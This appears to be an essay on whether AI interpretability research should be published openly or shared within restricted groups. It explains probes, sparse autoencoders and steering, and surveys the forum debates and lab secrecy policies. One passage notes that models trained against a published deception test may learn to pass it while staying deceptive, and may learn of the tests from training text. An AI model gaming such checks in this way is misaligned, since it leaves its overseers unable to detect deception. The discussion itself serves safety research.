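# The Case for Publishing Interpretability Research Openly

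## What interpretability research produces and what it means to publish it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining the computation inside the model. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's abilities by hand. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and the model gains abilities such as translation or programming through that process. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). By working out these mechanisms, researchers hope to spot signs of dangerous reasoning in a model, predict how it will act in new situations, and control it more precisely.

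Interpretability researchers have disagreed since early 2023 about how much of their work to make public. Open publication means releasing a paper to everyone, along with any code, data and trained tools behind it. Under restricted sharing, a team gives its results only to chosen people or organisations that agree to limits on how they use them.

### From text to activations

A language model writes one piece of text at a time. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta that researchers often study, the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes a change and adds the change to it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives the rule as

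h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the list as it enters layer l and F is that layer's own computation. Researchers call the list the residual stream, and *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes it as a running summary of the text so far. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. The scores become probabilities, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the whole computation runs again.

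Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the model's weights, or parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations depend on the input. Anyone who wants to know what a model is doing with a particular sentence needs its activations, and needs the weights to compute them.

### Reading and changing a city

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept. Single entries in the list ("neurons") tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many entries. The further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

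Suppose the concept is the continent a city belongs to. A researcher can run a model on sentences that mention Paris, Tokyo and a few thousand other cities, save the activations at each city's name, and label each set with the right continent. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. If the probe predicts the correct continent for cities outside its training data, the continent can be read from the activations. The probe's weights also give a direction, the combination of entries that separates one answer from another, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains in detail.

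To show that a model uses the information found in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this kind of test, with 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates. In one example, the researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of the feature thought to encode the continent. Then they run it on "Paris is in the continent of", overwrite the feature with Tokyo's value, and let the model finish. If it now answers "Asia", the feature carries the continent. They repeat the edit on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should not change. If the model still answers "French", the feature holds only the continent, while "Japanese" means it holds the language too. A method's score is the average of two rates: how often the targeted fact changes as intended and how often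 the other facts stay the same.

The second step matters because the two kinds of evidence can conflict. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) reports that a probe could read population information from a model's activations, but edits along the probe's direction did not change the output consistently. Replacing a larger part of the model's internal state did. In *More than Correlation* (2023), by contrast, shifting Tokyo's activations until a probe read them as the latitude and longitude of Buenos Aires moved the model's guesses about the country from Asia to South America.

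A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find features without being given a target. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a short list of active features and then rebuild the original activations from that list. For Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues trained one that expands 4,096 activation values into 16,384 possible features. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total amount of feature activity, so most features are zero on any given input. Because the training uses no labels, somebody still has to work out that a certain feature responds to, say, Asian cities. The rebuilding is also imperfect, and any explanation based on the autoencoder leaves out whatever information it loses.

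Steering changes what a model does by adding to or removing from its activations, without changing its weights. The formula is h' = h + λv, where v is a direction and λ sets the strength. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) computes such a direction by averaging a model's activations over sentences about one country, subtracting the average over a set of Western comparison sentences, and scaling the difference to length one. During generation, the method adds a multiple of this direction at layer 24, which was chosen in a pilot on Nigeria. A scoring procedure then checks whether the text has become recognisably about the chosen country.

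Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude, the company's own model, four questions about France: its capital, language, continent and currency. When they replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and changed nothing else, Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This single edit changed all four answers, which is good evidence that the four computations use a shared representation of the country.

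### What a team can release

All of this work leaves several separate products behind, and a team can publish some and hold back others.

The written result describes the method and the finding, which may be enough for a competent reader to rebuild a simple technique. With the code, the reader doesn't have to rebuild it or guess at details the text left out. Some code also has many uses beyond the experiment it came from. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) released a library for reading and editing the internals of open models. With three lines of code, a researcher can activate three chosen neurons and turn a model's "truth" into "lie". The library can save the experiment as a file that somebody else can run.

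Data here means the prompts, labels and test cases. Huang and colleagues put their questions about cities online, and other groups have used them. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, includes the questions on country, continent and language, and reports that methods can generally locate these three attributes separately.

Trained tools are the finished probes and autoencoders. Training them takes a lot of computation, so releasing them saves other people from having to train their own. The method in *SLAM* (2026) needed no autoencoder training of its own because it relies on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders covering every layer of Google's Gemma 2. Releasing tools also lets other people inspect them. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran the city test on four autoencoders that other people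 had published for a small OpenAI model. At the first layer they examined, the best autoencoder scored 73 out of 100 at changing a city's country but not its continent, and the other three scored between 43 and 59. Plain neurons scored 71, and a method that learns from labelled examples scored 94. The test was small, with 40 cities and one old model, but they could run it only because the autoencoders were public.

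The last item is the weights of the model under study. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and therefore inspect its internals. "Open source" requires more than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. For some research, the final weights are not enough. To study how training data shaped a feature, researchers also need the data or saved copies of the model from earlier in training. With closed models, the developer keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through an app or a programming interface.

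In July 2026, Anthropic published a long paper, a plain-language summary, code for the core methods and an interactive demonstration that runs on open-weight models, but it did not publish Claude's weights.

### Who gets to see it

The choice of audience is separate from the choice of what to release. The smallest audience is the team itself. The next smallest is a few colleagues trusted to keep a private draft, often a shared document, confidential. A post on a forum for AI safety researchers is public, though most of the forum's regular readers share an interest in safety. A paper on a preprint server reaches academics who would not count a blog post as research. A conference paper adds peer review and a much more mixed readership, including many people whose job is to make models more capable. A publicity campaign, with a summary for lay readers, a demonstration and social media posts,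 reaches people who will never open the paper.

These steps correspond only loosely to the number of readers. A forum post can reach more people in a day than a conference paper does if a thread about it spreads. A project can also move from one step to another. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of exchange with one of Anthropic's researchers in May and June 2026, while the company was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. The public saw the work in July.

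A developer can also share access to the model instead of results. White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's activations or weights as well as its outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators typically have only black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the replies.

### Reproduction, replication and closed models

Publication is supposed to let other people check a result, either by reproducing it or by replicating it. Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same model and data, such as running Huang and colleagues' code on Llama 2 7B with the same cities. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, data or models, such as checking whether continent and language can be separated in a different model, using a new list of cities. A successful reproduction rules out some mistakes in how an experiment was run or reported,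 but it can repeat a flaw in the design. Replication is the stricter test of whether the claim holds more widely.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes much the same distinction. Usage varies elsewhere. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computer science, used the two words the other way round until 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Older computing papers may therefore say "replication" for what is now called reproduction. Neither word fits work on commercial language models well, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), partly because the model may have changed between the first study and the second.

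Interpretability poses a more basic difficulty, because an outsider would need Claude's activations to reproduce the France experiment, and commercial interfaces do not supply them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model that exposes its internal states, and they conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that outsiders cannot study the internal mechanisms of closed models. Developers also retire old models, after which no one outside can repeat even experiments on the outputs. Unless the developer grants white-box access, outsiders can test the finding only on another model whose weights they can download.

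Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked for a public review of the work, tested its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that they held up. This makes it much more likely that the phenomenon is real and not a quirk of one company's model or software, but it cannot confirm any particular reading that Anthropic took from Claude. If the claims had failed in Qwen, nobody outside Anthropic could have said whether the original claim was wrong or the two models work differently.

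The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most university groups own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, far behind the best open models of the time. Shared services, including their own NDIF, are meant to close that gap by running experiments on large models for many researchers at once.

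### How publication came into dispute

In early 2023 several people in AI safety, including some who had long supported interpretability, argued publicly that understanding how models work could also help others with capabilities research, meaning work intended to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Some proposed that researchers first share their riskier findings with a few trusted people and organisations. Others wanted a closed network whose members would share freely with each other. Many interpretability researchers replied that the field should keep publishing nearly all of its work.

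Much of the disagreement is about facts. The two sides disagree about how much the field's growth depends on newcomers being able to read the papers and use the tools, and about how much published interpretability work has helped capabilities research, or will once the methods improve. They also disagree about whether a small group of trusted readers would catch the errors that a large, unselected public catches. Companies are beginning to cite internal evidence in their safety claims, which are statements that a model's risk is below some level, backed by evidence. This makes it more pressing to settle whether people who can't check such evidence have any reason to trust it.

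## The argument for publishing by default

Defenders of open publication mostly accept that it carries some risk. They argue that interpretability researchers should publish unless they have a particular reason to hold a result back, because publishing will usually help interpretability more than it helps capabilities research. Much of the case appears in Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a forum post that collected short statements from researchers and drew a long comment thread. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms in detail. Hobbhahn and Chan were themselves among those who wanted riskier findings to be shared with a restricted group first.

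Several of their contributors were less cautious. One, listed only as Richard, called it "really straightforwardly good" to publish almost all of this work. He ranked the danger far below other concerns, and suspected that the objections came more from a moral rule against helping capabilities research than from an estimate of the effects.

### Nanda's position in 2023

Neel Nanda, who was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team by 2025, gave a more qualified answer in the same post. He wanted a large field that included academics and people excited about making models more capable, and he accepted that such a field could not meet a standard of doing no harm.

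Nanda worried about direct help, where a paper gives a capabilities researcher a usable idea. His example was Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers that had cited this work as a core motivation. Nanda thought researchers should ask before publishing whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He didn't think they should try to track indirect help, such as attracting people to the field or producing a basic insight that somebody later builds on, because it was too hard to predict and trying would paralyse people. He thought newcomers in particular worried about it far too much.

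He also thought that the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, and that if publishing a result would do net harm, the team should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another contributor, held a similar view of work too risky to publish. Casper added that many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and that publishing these methods might be especially important.

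The argument for publishing by default doesn't depend on interpretability staying useless for capabilities. Nanda thought it had done little for either safety or capabilities because researchers weren't yet very good at it, and he expected the two effects to grow together. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he went further and said that safety work that doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work. Safety research aims at models that do what people want, and such models are commercially valuable. His test is whether the work advances safety more than general capabilities. This test is easier to defend than the claim that interpretability never helps capabilities, but harder to apply, because it requires comparing two effects that are both difficult to see.

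### Four premises

The wider case for openness combines four premises, which a reader can accept or reject separately: few people work on interpretability, so each of them gains more from a shared result; openness draws academics into the field; outsiders find errors; and safety claims need evidence that others can check.

A commenter on the post argued that publishing greatly improves interpretability's progress relative to capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. Suppose, for illustration, that interpretability has 100 researchers and capabilities has 10,000, and that a paper saves each field one person-year of work. The paper then saves 1 per cent of a year's effort in interpretability and 0.01 per cent in capabilities.

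But a useful paper often saves work for every reader. If all 10,000 capabilities researchers save a day, their field gains the same proportion as 100 interpretability researchers who each save a day. So interpretability doesn't gain more just because it has fewer researchers. The paper must also be more useful to them than to everyone else. That is plausible for a paper that finds one more mechanism in one more model, which Hobbhahn and Chan rated as very low risk, but much less plausible for a general insight into how language models compute. In another 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours also said the field had grown from roughly a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years, and Nanda thought it was attracting too many newcomers relative to other kinds of safety research.

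Publishing openly can help recruit researchers to interpretability. Academics need publications for their careers, and students without connections can't build on a document that circulates only among friends. One commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that academics will publish something anyway. The commenter said colleagues there were producing many papers that safety researchers might class as capabilities research, and would switch to interpretability if it looked interesting or prestigious enough. Each switch would add a researcher to interpretability and remove one from the other field, a benefit missing from the head-count argument.

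The same commenter expected these recruits to drift towards dual-use work. Another objected that if the prestige comes from capabilities researchers, they will give most of it to results that help them. Nanda shared some of this concern and said he would be sad if the field came to admire better models more than a better understanding of them. Recruitment therefore helps only as long as the recruits keep trying to understand models.

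Researchers also tend to study the models they can access. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a submission to the US government, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) reported that interpretability work on reasoning models had concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had deployed its reasoning models earlier but gave researchers no access to their internals. They wrote that closed interfaces were "strangling progress". This is evidence about open models more than open papers, and it comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Bau directs NDIF, the shared research service, and McGrath co-founded an interpretability company. They also argue that interpretability is the key to dominance in AI. If they are right, publishing it could advance capabilities considerably.

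Hobbhahn and Chan expected researchers to check their findings more carefully when they know that strangers will read them. Those readers can also find errors the team missed. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a paper he had supervised on how tiny networks perform a mathematical operation called group composition. A second paper found that the first had missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both.

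The case for open publication depends on the claim that nobody can pick the right readers in advance. More readers tend to find more errors, but a team that knew its best critics could simply send them a draft. In 2026 Anthropic both sent its global workspace paper to selected critics and published it openly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepted the central scientific claim but was not convinced of all the finer details.

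**Checkable safety evidence.** The last premise concerns trust, and it would hold even if publishing didn't speed up research. The founders of Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, wrote at its launch in 2024 that companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because they have a commercial interest in the answer. They planned to release their auditing tools openly and test them on open-weight models, where anyone could check the results, before taking the tools to AI companies and governments. In a later funding appeal, Transluce again argued for developing oversight technology in public so that the public can vet it.

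Ai2, a non-profit that builds fully open models, goes further in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), arguing that researchers need a model's training data, code and intermediate versions to assess claims about its safety. Both organisations make open tools or models, so their support for openness is unsurprising. But the argument holds whoever makes it, because a sceptic has no reason to be persuaded by evidence that only the developer can examine. A published paper only partly solves this problem, since outsiders still have to take the developer's word for what a method found in a closed model.

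### Tools that improve through use

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post also quoted at length from 1a3orn, who argues that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they think of interpretability as a theoretical programme that a single great insight might complete. If that were true, a small closed group could perhaps find the insight without much loss.

1a3orn sees interpretability as at least partly toolmaking. Tools improve through thousands of small changes, most of them prompted by use. Early cars went through many changes to become modern ones. Open-source libraries for building neural networks improved because thousands of users complained, corrected documentation, added options or rewrote components. On this view, success in interpretability would look like an excellent software package that everyone who trains a model also uses to look inside it. A closed group would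 lose most of the users whose complaints improve the package.

1a3orn conceded that such tools would probably speed up capabilities too, but still preferred a world where capabilities arrived six months sooner and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. 1a3orn also acknowledged that the tool-making picture might be wrong, and that the truth must be some mixture. The argument is strongest for code and trained autoencoders, which break in ways their makers don't foresee. It gives much less reason to publish theoretical results, which a few capable readers may be able to develop just as well.

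### The relative-speed calculation

The claim about relative progress can be put exactly. Let Ts be the number of years until interpretability is good enough to keep advanced AI safe, and Tc the number of years until AI has some dangerous capability. The safety margin is Tc − Ts, which is positive if interpretability is ready first. Suppose publication shortens Ts by a fraction a and Tc by a fraction b. The margin becomes (1 − b)·Tc − (1 − a)·Ts, so it changes by

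a·Ts − b·Tc

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that interpretability is 8 years away (Ts) and the dangerous capability is 5 years away (Tc), and that publication shortens the first by 10 per cent (a) and the second by 1 per cent (b). Publication then brings interpretability forward by 0.8 years and the dangerous capability forward by 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The margin improves by 0.75 years, or nine months.

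Publication improves the margin if b is below its break-even value of a·Ts/Tc, or 16 per cent. This value is higher than a because interpretability has further to go in this example, so the same percentage saves it more time. Hobbhahn and Chan worry that interpretability will become useful for capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for safety. Under this formula, if a and b both become five times larger, so does the gain. Publication does harm on this measure only if b/a exceeds Ts/Tc.

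Other inputs give quite different answers. A sceptic in the thread guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10 per cent, which is the value of b in the second and third rows below. All the rows are illustrative.

| Ts (years) | Tc (years) | a | b | Change in margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 10% | 1% | +0.75 |
| 8 | 5 | 10% | 10% | +0.30 |
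| 8 | 5 | 5% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 5% | −0.10 |

The same formula applies to 1a3orn's trade. Cutting six months from a five-year Tc makes b 10 per cent. If Ts is 8 years, the trade improves the margin as long as open tools shorten the wait for interpretability by more than 6.25 per cent.

Nobody has measured a or b, and Ts and Tc are forecasts. Even whether the evidence puts b above zero depends partly on what counts as interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that work interpreting particular networks had caused very few capability gains. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also counts informal studies of attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words, and credits them with many fundamental improvements. Under that broader definition, b is clearly above zero.

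Ts has a worse problem, because people disagree about what "good enough" means. By 2025 Nanda had concluded that interpretability had not achieved the full understanding of models that people had hoped for, and he no longer expected it to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. People who require that guarantee may have to set Ts at "never", which makes the formula useless, while those who would settle for monitors that are cheap to run and catch many dangerous requests can choose a much smaller number.

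Publishing can also improve the margin and still leave interpretability too late. In the first example, interpretability arrives three years too late without publication and two and a quarter years too late with it. The nine months gained are useful only if partly developed interpretability provides some protection.

### Where the argument stops

The calculation so far compares publishing with telling nobody. A more realistic alternative is restricted sharing, such as the closed research community that Nate Soares, another contributor to the post, said he would prefer. With the first set of numbers, a trusted network that leaked nothing would have to keep about 94 per cent of the 0.8-year benefit to interpretability to match open publication. If b were 10 per cent instead, it would have to keep only about 38 per cent. Publishing is better than telling nobody in both cases, but the choice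 between publishing and restricted sharing depends heavily on b.

A default is also a rule for ordinary results, so it may not suit important ones. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a small number of publishing decisions to account for most of the impact, good or bad. Five harmless papers are therefore poor evidence that a sixth, more important one would also be harmless.

A commenter in the thread asked whether a researcher should publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in terms that people easily understand. A defender of publication called this extreme case unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is faster interpretability research, and a team with this tool has more or less finished that research. In the formula, Ts is zero for that team, so publishing can no longer bring interpretability forward and any positive b counts against publishing. But Ts may still be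 years for every other developer, and outsiders would still need a way to check that the tool's explanations were true.

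## The argument for keeping some results private

The best-known case for withholding interpretability results comes from a supporter of the field. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had kept its own research private by default since 2018. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he counted interpretability among the best incremental research that many people can do to improve humanity's odds with AI, but he thought that if it succeeded, it would eventually help people build more capable models too.

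His argument was mainly about timing. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought it needed to grow, and that keeping research private would hinder this. But he expected that a field good enough to matter would come across serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and that it would have to start working in private before then. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

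Soares conceded that sharing less widely slows research, and he thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities work. He also accepted that open sharing could in principle bring dangerous AI sooner and still improve the odds of surviving it, though he doubted it would in practice.

The post gives no test for when the field should stop publishing openly. One commenter suggested stopping "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere". But the papers leading up to the result would already be public by then, and a capable reader might work out the last step alone.

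### Why the two kinds of usefulness may rise together

Soares's prediction depends on the idea that understanding how a machine works helps people both control it and improve it. The more understanding a method yields, the more it should help both safety and capabilities. Engineers have so far learned little from interpretability that they could not learn by trial and error. If this is right, its harmless record is what one would expect from weak tools, and is almost no evidence about strong ones. Hobbhahn and Chan made this argument in 2023, suggesting that interpretability was perhaps just too far behind the state of the art to be useful, which could change once it caught up.

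Lucius, a contributor to their post, suggested that safety would require enough understanding to write a language model by hand, with ordinary code instead of training, that performs roughly as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Nobody could do anything like that. He thought people who understood models that well could probably also build much better ones, because researchers had found current designs largely by guesswork and had little reason to think them close to the best possible.

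The second half of this argument is plausible, but the first half sets a very high standard for interpretability. Useful monitors need far less understanding of a model, so interpretability could provide much of its safety benefit before it reaches the level that worried Lucius.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more than capabilities. The commenter compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. Some insights may favor safety, but researchers might not learn which ones until years after publication.

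Capabilities researchers may also become more interested in interpretability as models grow. A commenter on Soares's post had been sceptical of the danger because most advances seemed to come from trial and error in model design. But trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, a point that came up in a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared. Researchers may therefore start looking elsewhere for ideas.

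By 2026 some interpretability researchers were openly working on how models are built. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced in February that it wanted to use its tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls on the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. Both examples make it harder to assume that interpretability tools will only be used for inspection, though neither is evidence that interpretability has already made models much more capable.

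### What proportionality does to the calculation

In the relative-speed formula, proportionality means that b, the speed-up to capabilities, is a fixed multiple k of a, the speed-up to interpretability. The change in the safety margin becomes

a·(Ts − k·Tc)

If the benefits and harms of publishing grow in proportion, stronger tools make the net gain or loss larger but never turn one into the other. Proportionality also explains why the record is so uninformative, because nobody can measure the ratio between benefits and harms while both are close to zero.

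The result is different when the alternative to publishing is a closed network. If the network leaks nothing and preserves 80 per cent of the benefit to interpretability, publishing adds only the remaining 20 per cent but still causes all the harm from advancing capabilities. The table uses the earlier illustrative values of 8 years for Ts and 5 years for Tc.

| a | b | Publishing compared with telling nobody (months) | Publishing compared with the network (months) |
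|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 5% | +6.6 | −1.1 |
| 20% | 10% | +13.2 | −2.2 |
| 20% | 40% | −4.8 | −20.2 |

In the first three rows, b is half of a, and publishing is better than silence but worse than the network. With strong tools the wrong choice loses about two months, but with weak tools it loses only about three days, so a field could follow the wrong policy for years without noticing.

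In the last row b is twice a, and publishing is worse than telling nobody. This could happen if capabilities researchers gain nothing from interpretability until they can learn more from it than from trial and error, and then gain a lot at once. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists. Soares's case for eventual closure depends on either a rising ratio of this kind or a network that works well.

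Hobbhahn and Chan also considered a reply that the formula leaves out. Capability gains from understanding may be better than gains from scale and guesswork, because they could produce models that are both more efficient and easier to interpret. But Hobbhahn and Chan expected other developers to quickly modify such designs by trial and error, losing some of the interpretability.

### A few papers may do most of the harm

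A record of past papers is even more likely to be unrepresentative if a few papers cause most of the harm. Suppose that one interpretability paper in 100 does serious harm. There would still be a 61 per cent chance that 50 papers in a row did none. Someone who initially thought "one in 100" and "none" were equally likely should still give "one in 100" a 38 per cent chance after seeing those 50 papers.

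Hobbhahn and Chan gave the example of a breakthrough on superposition, the way models pack many features into the same neurons. It could greatly improve researchers' ability to read a model's computations, but it might also show them how to design models that run at a tenth of the cost. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a method for separating features was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into the architecture. Sparse autoencoders, which the field has since widely adopted, are a method for separating features.

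As they acknowledged, the largest benefits may also come from a few papers, so concentration alone doesn't favour secrecy. Their case for caution relies more on the fact that a team can publish a withheld result later but can't make readers forget a published one. Delay still has a downside, since most interpretability researchers can't use the result until it is published.

James Payor, a commenter on their post, raised this kind of worry about Anthropic's transformer circuits papers, which explain how parts of a language model combine to carry out simple computations and include the work on induction heads. Payor called the work great and was glad to have read it, but still expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". The papers attract both people who want to understand models and people who want to design better ones, and Payor thought capabilities work had more people, more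 attention and stronger incentives behind it.

Payor described a repeating pattern in which researchers come to understand a network a little better, somebody uses that understanding to build a larger or more complicated one, and the new network is again poorly understood. When another commenter suggested that progress would favour more understandable models, Payor answered that someone could build a powerful AI out of well-understood parts without understanding the whole. But Payor said that not much had happened yet in either direction, so the verdict on the transformer circuits papers was mostly a prediction.

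### Restricted sharing first

Hobbhahn and Chan take a position between Payor's and publishing by default. They would publish low-risk work widely, but first show work with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations. They thought most of a project's direct safety benefit came from a fairly small community working on similar problems, so restricting access at first would lose less than it appears to. They saw the other benefits of a large audience, such as attracting newcomers or earning citations, as vaguer or more personal.

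This policy works only if someone can tell the risky work from the rest. Hobbhahn and Chan thought foundational insights carried the most risk, because they can change how people design and train models. They thought probes and other detection methods carried less. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) considered it much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because its developers could use knowledge of its plans to train it to plan better. They also considered explanations meant for humans much safer than ones an AI could use to improve itself.

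These distinctions are hard to apply. Overseers need to know a model's plans to catch it preparing to do something dangerous, so one of the riskier subjects on this list is also one of the most useful for safety. Models can also read explanations written for humans.

Hobbhahn and Chan also wanted to keep some tests in reserve, for reasons unrelated to capabilities. If a developer trains its models against a published test for deception, the models may learn to pass it while remaining deceptive in ways it doesn't cover. Future models may also encounter descriptions of the tests, and filters are unlikely to catch them all. This is a good reason to withhold particular test cases, but a weaker reason to withhold the method, which other researchers can improve without seeing those cases.

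Hobbhahn soon tried the policy at Apollo Research, an organisation he directed that tests AI models for deception. Apollo Research (2023) adopted what it called differential publishing. Every new project starts as secret, meaning only named people may know its contents. It can then become private, which opens it to all staff and perhaps to selected outsiders, or public. Anyone who wants wider access has to make the case for it, though the organisation also promised to actively try to publish everything it judged safe. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept both the policy and the requirement to justify wider access. One organisation has therefore found the policy workable enough to keep for more than two years, though it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether it withheld the right things.

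In his contribution to the 2023 post, Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all than to restrict who sees it, because it could be misused or copied however carefully the team handles it. He allowed for exceptions, such as work that helps a more cautious developer stay competitive, and wanted anyone who does risky work to have no financial stake in its success. He also doubted that interpretability was the right category to worry about, since any basic research on how models learn can carry the same risk.

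If Casper is right, a trusted network is much less necessary, because researchers should drop many of the projects it would protect. But his advice works best when researchers can see the danger before they start. Soares expected them to stumble on capability improvements during ordinary interpretability work. Once that happens, it is too late to choose a different project, and they can only decide whom to tell.

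### Keeping a network closed

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, assumed that some of its safety research would turn up ways to make models more capable, and set detailed rules for handling such results in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy sorted projects into secret, private and public, the three levels that Apollo Research later adapted. Each restricted project had a written list of the people or groups who knew about it, which could include outsiders. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outside advisers agreed. Anyone who deliberately leaked information, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

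Conjecture explained the need for such rules with a calculation. If each of 30 people independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if each person's chance is 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent if each person's chance is 90 per cent.

Leaks weaken the case for restricted sharing. With a and b both at 10 per cent and the same waiting times as before, a network that never leaked had to preserve about 38 per cent of the benefit to interpretability to match open publication. If any leak does as much harm as publication and brings interpretability no extra benefit, a network of thirty people who are each 99 per cent reliable would have to preserve 54 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability, it would have to preserve 87 per cent. These figures overstate the harm from small leaks, since a remark at a conference rarely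 does as much damage as a paper with code. But a network that spans the field would have far more than 30 members and need to last for years, and Conjecture warned that secrets become harder to keep as they get older and more numerous.

The policy also shows the drawbacks of sharing results only within a network, even when nobody leaks. It describes 99 per cent of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because people share them, but tells staff to reveal nothing about restricted projects to colleagues who don't need to know. It warns that keeping secrets can take an emotional toll, and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to reveal them. A commenter who welcomed the policy predicted that projects would finish months late because teams would have to wait for a busy coordinator to approve each new reader.

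Conjecture's rules covered only the company and whoever it chose to trust. In September 2022, a forum user called porby proposed a research-sharing hub for the whole field in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. Anyone would be able to submit work, but only approved people could read it, under contracts requiring secrecy. One imagined user was an independent researcher who discovers a trick that makes models safer but also much faster to train, and who knows nobody well enough to tell.

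Porby then asked roughly a dozen people in the field what they thought of the proposal. They said it might be useful if it caught on, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had. The hub needed trusted experts to read submissions and connect researchers who couldn't see each other's work, but there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job. Porby also came to expect people at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. The proposal failed for lack of staff and users before any results could leak. Payor faced the same problem the following year. Asked how sharing within a trusted cluster could work beyond a single organisation, Payor had no better answer than keeping results within one research group.

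More recent proposals from Soares's circle rely on law instead of promises. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft international agreement argues that limiting large training runs is not enough, because better algorithms steadily make dangerous AI easier to build, so it also proposes restricting research in certain sensitive areas. A more detailed draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The treaty's *Article VIII* covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or cheaper to develop. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could publish or teach the banned research.

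*Article IX* doesn't mention interpretability, and most interpretability papers would fall outside it. A finding that made training much cheaper could fall within it, whatever the researcher had been trying to learn. The article would also require each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of this kind, which would at least give porby's imagined researcher a way to report one.

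## Whether open release built the field

Both sides of the dispute, including Soares, assume that open release helped interpretability grow. For several releases, another group's research can be traced back to the released code. It is much harder to estimate how much smaller the field would be without these releases, because several other things that attract researchers grew over the same years.

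### From Distill to a public library
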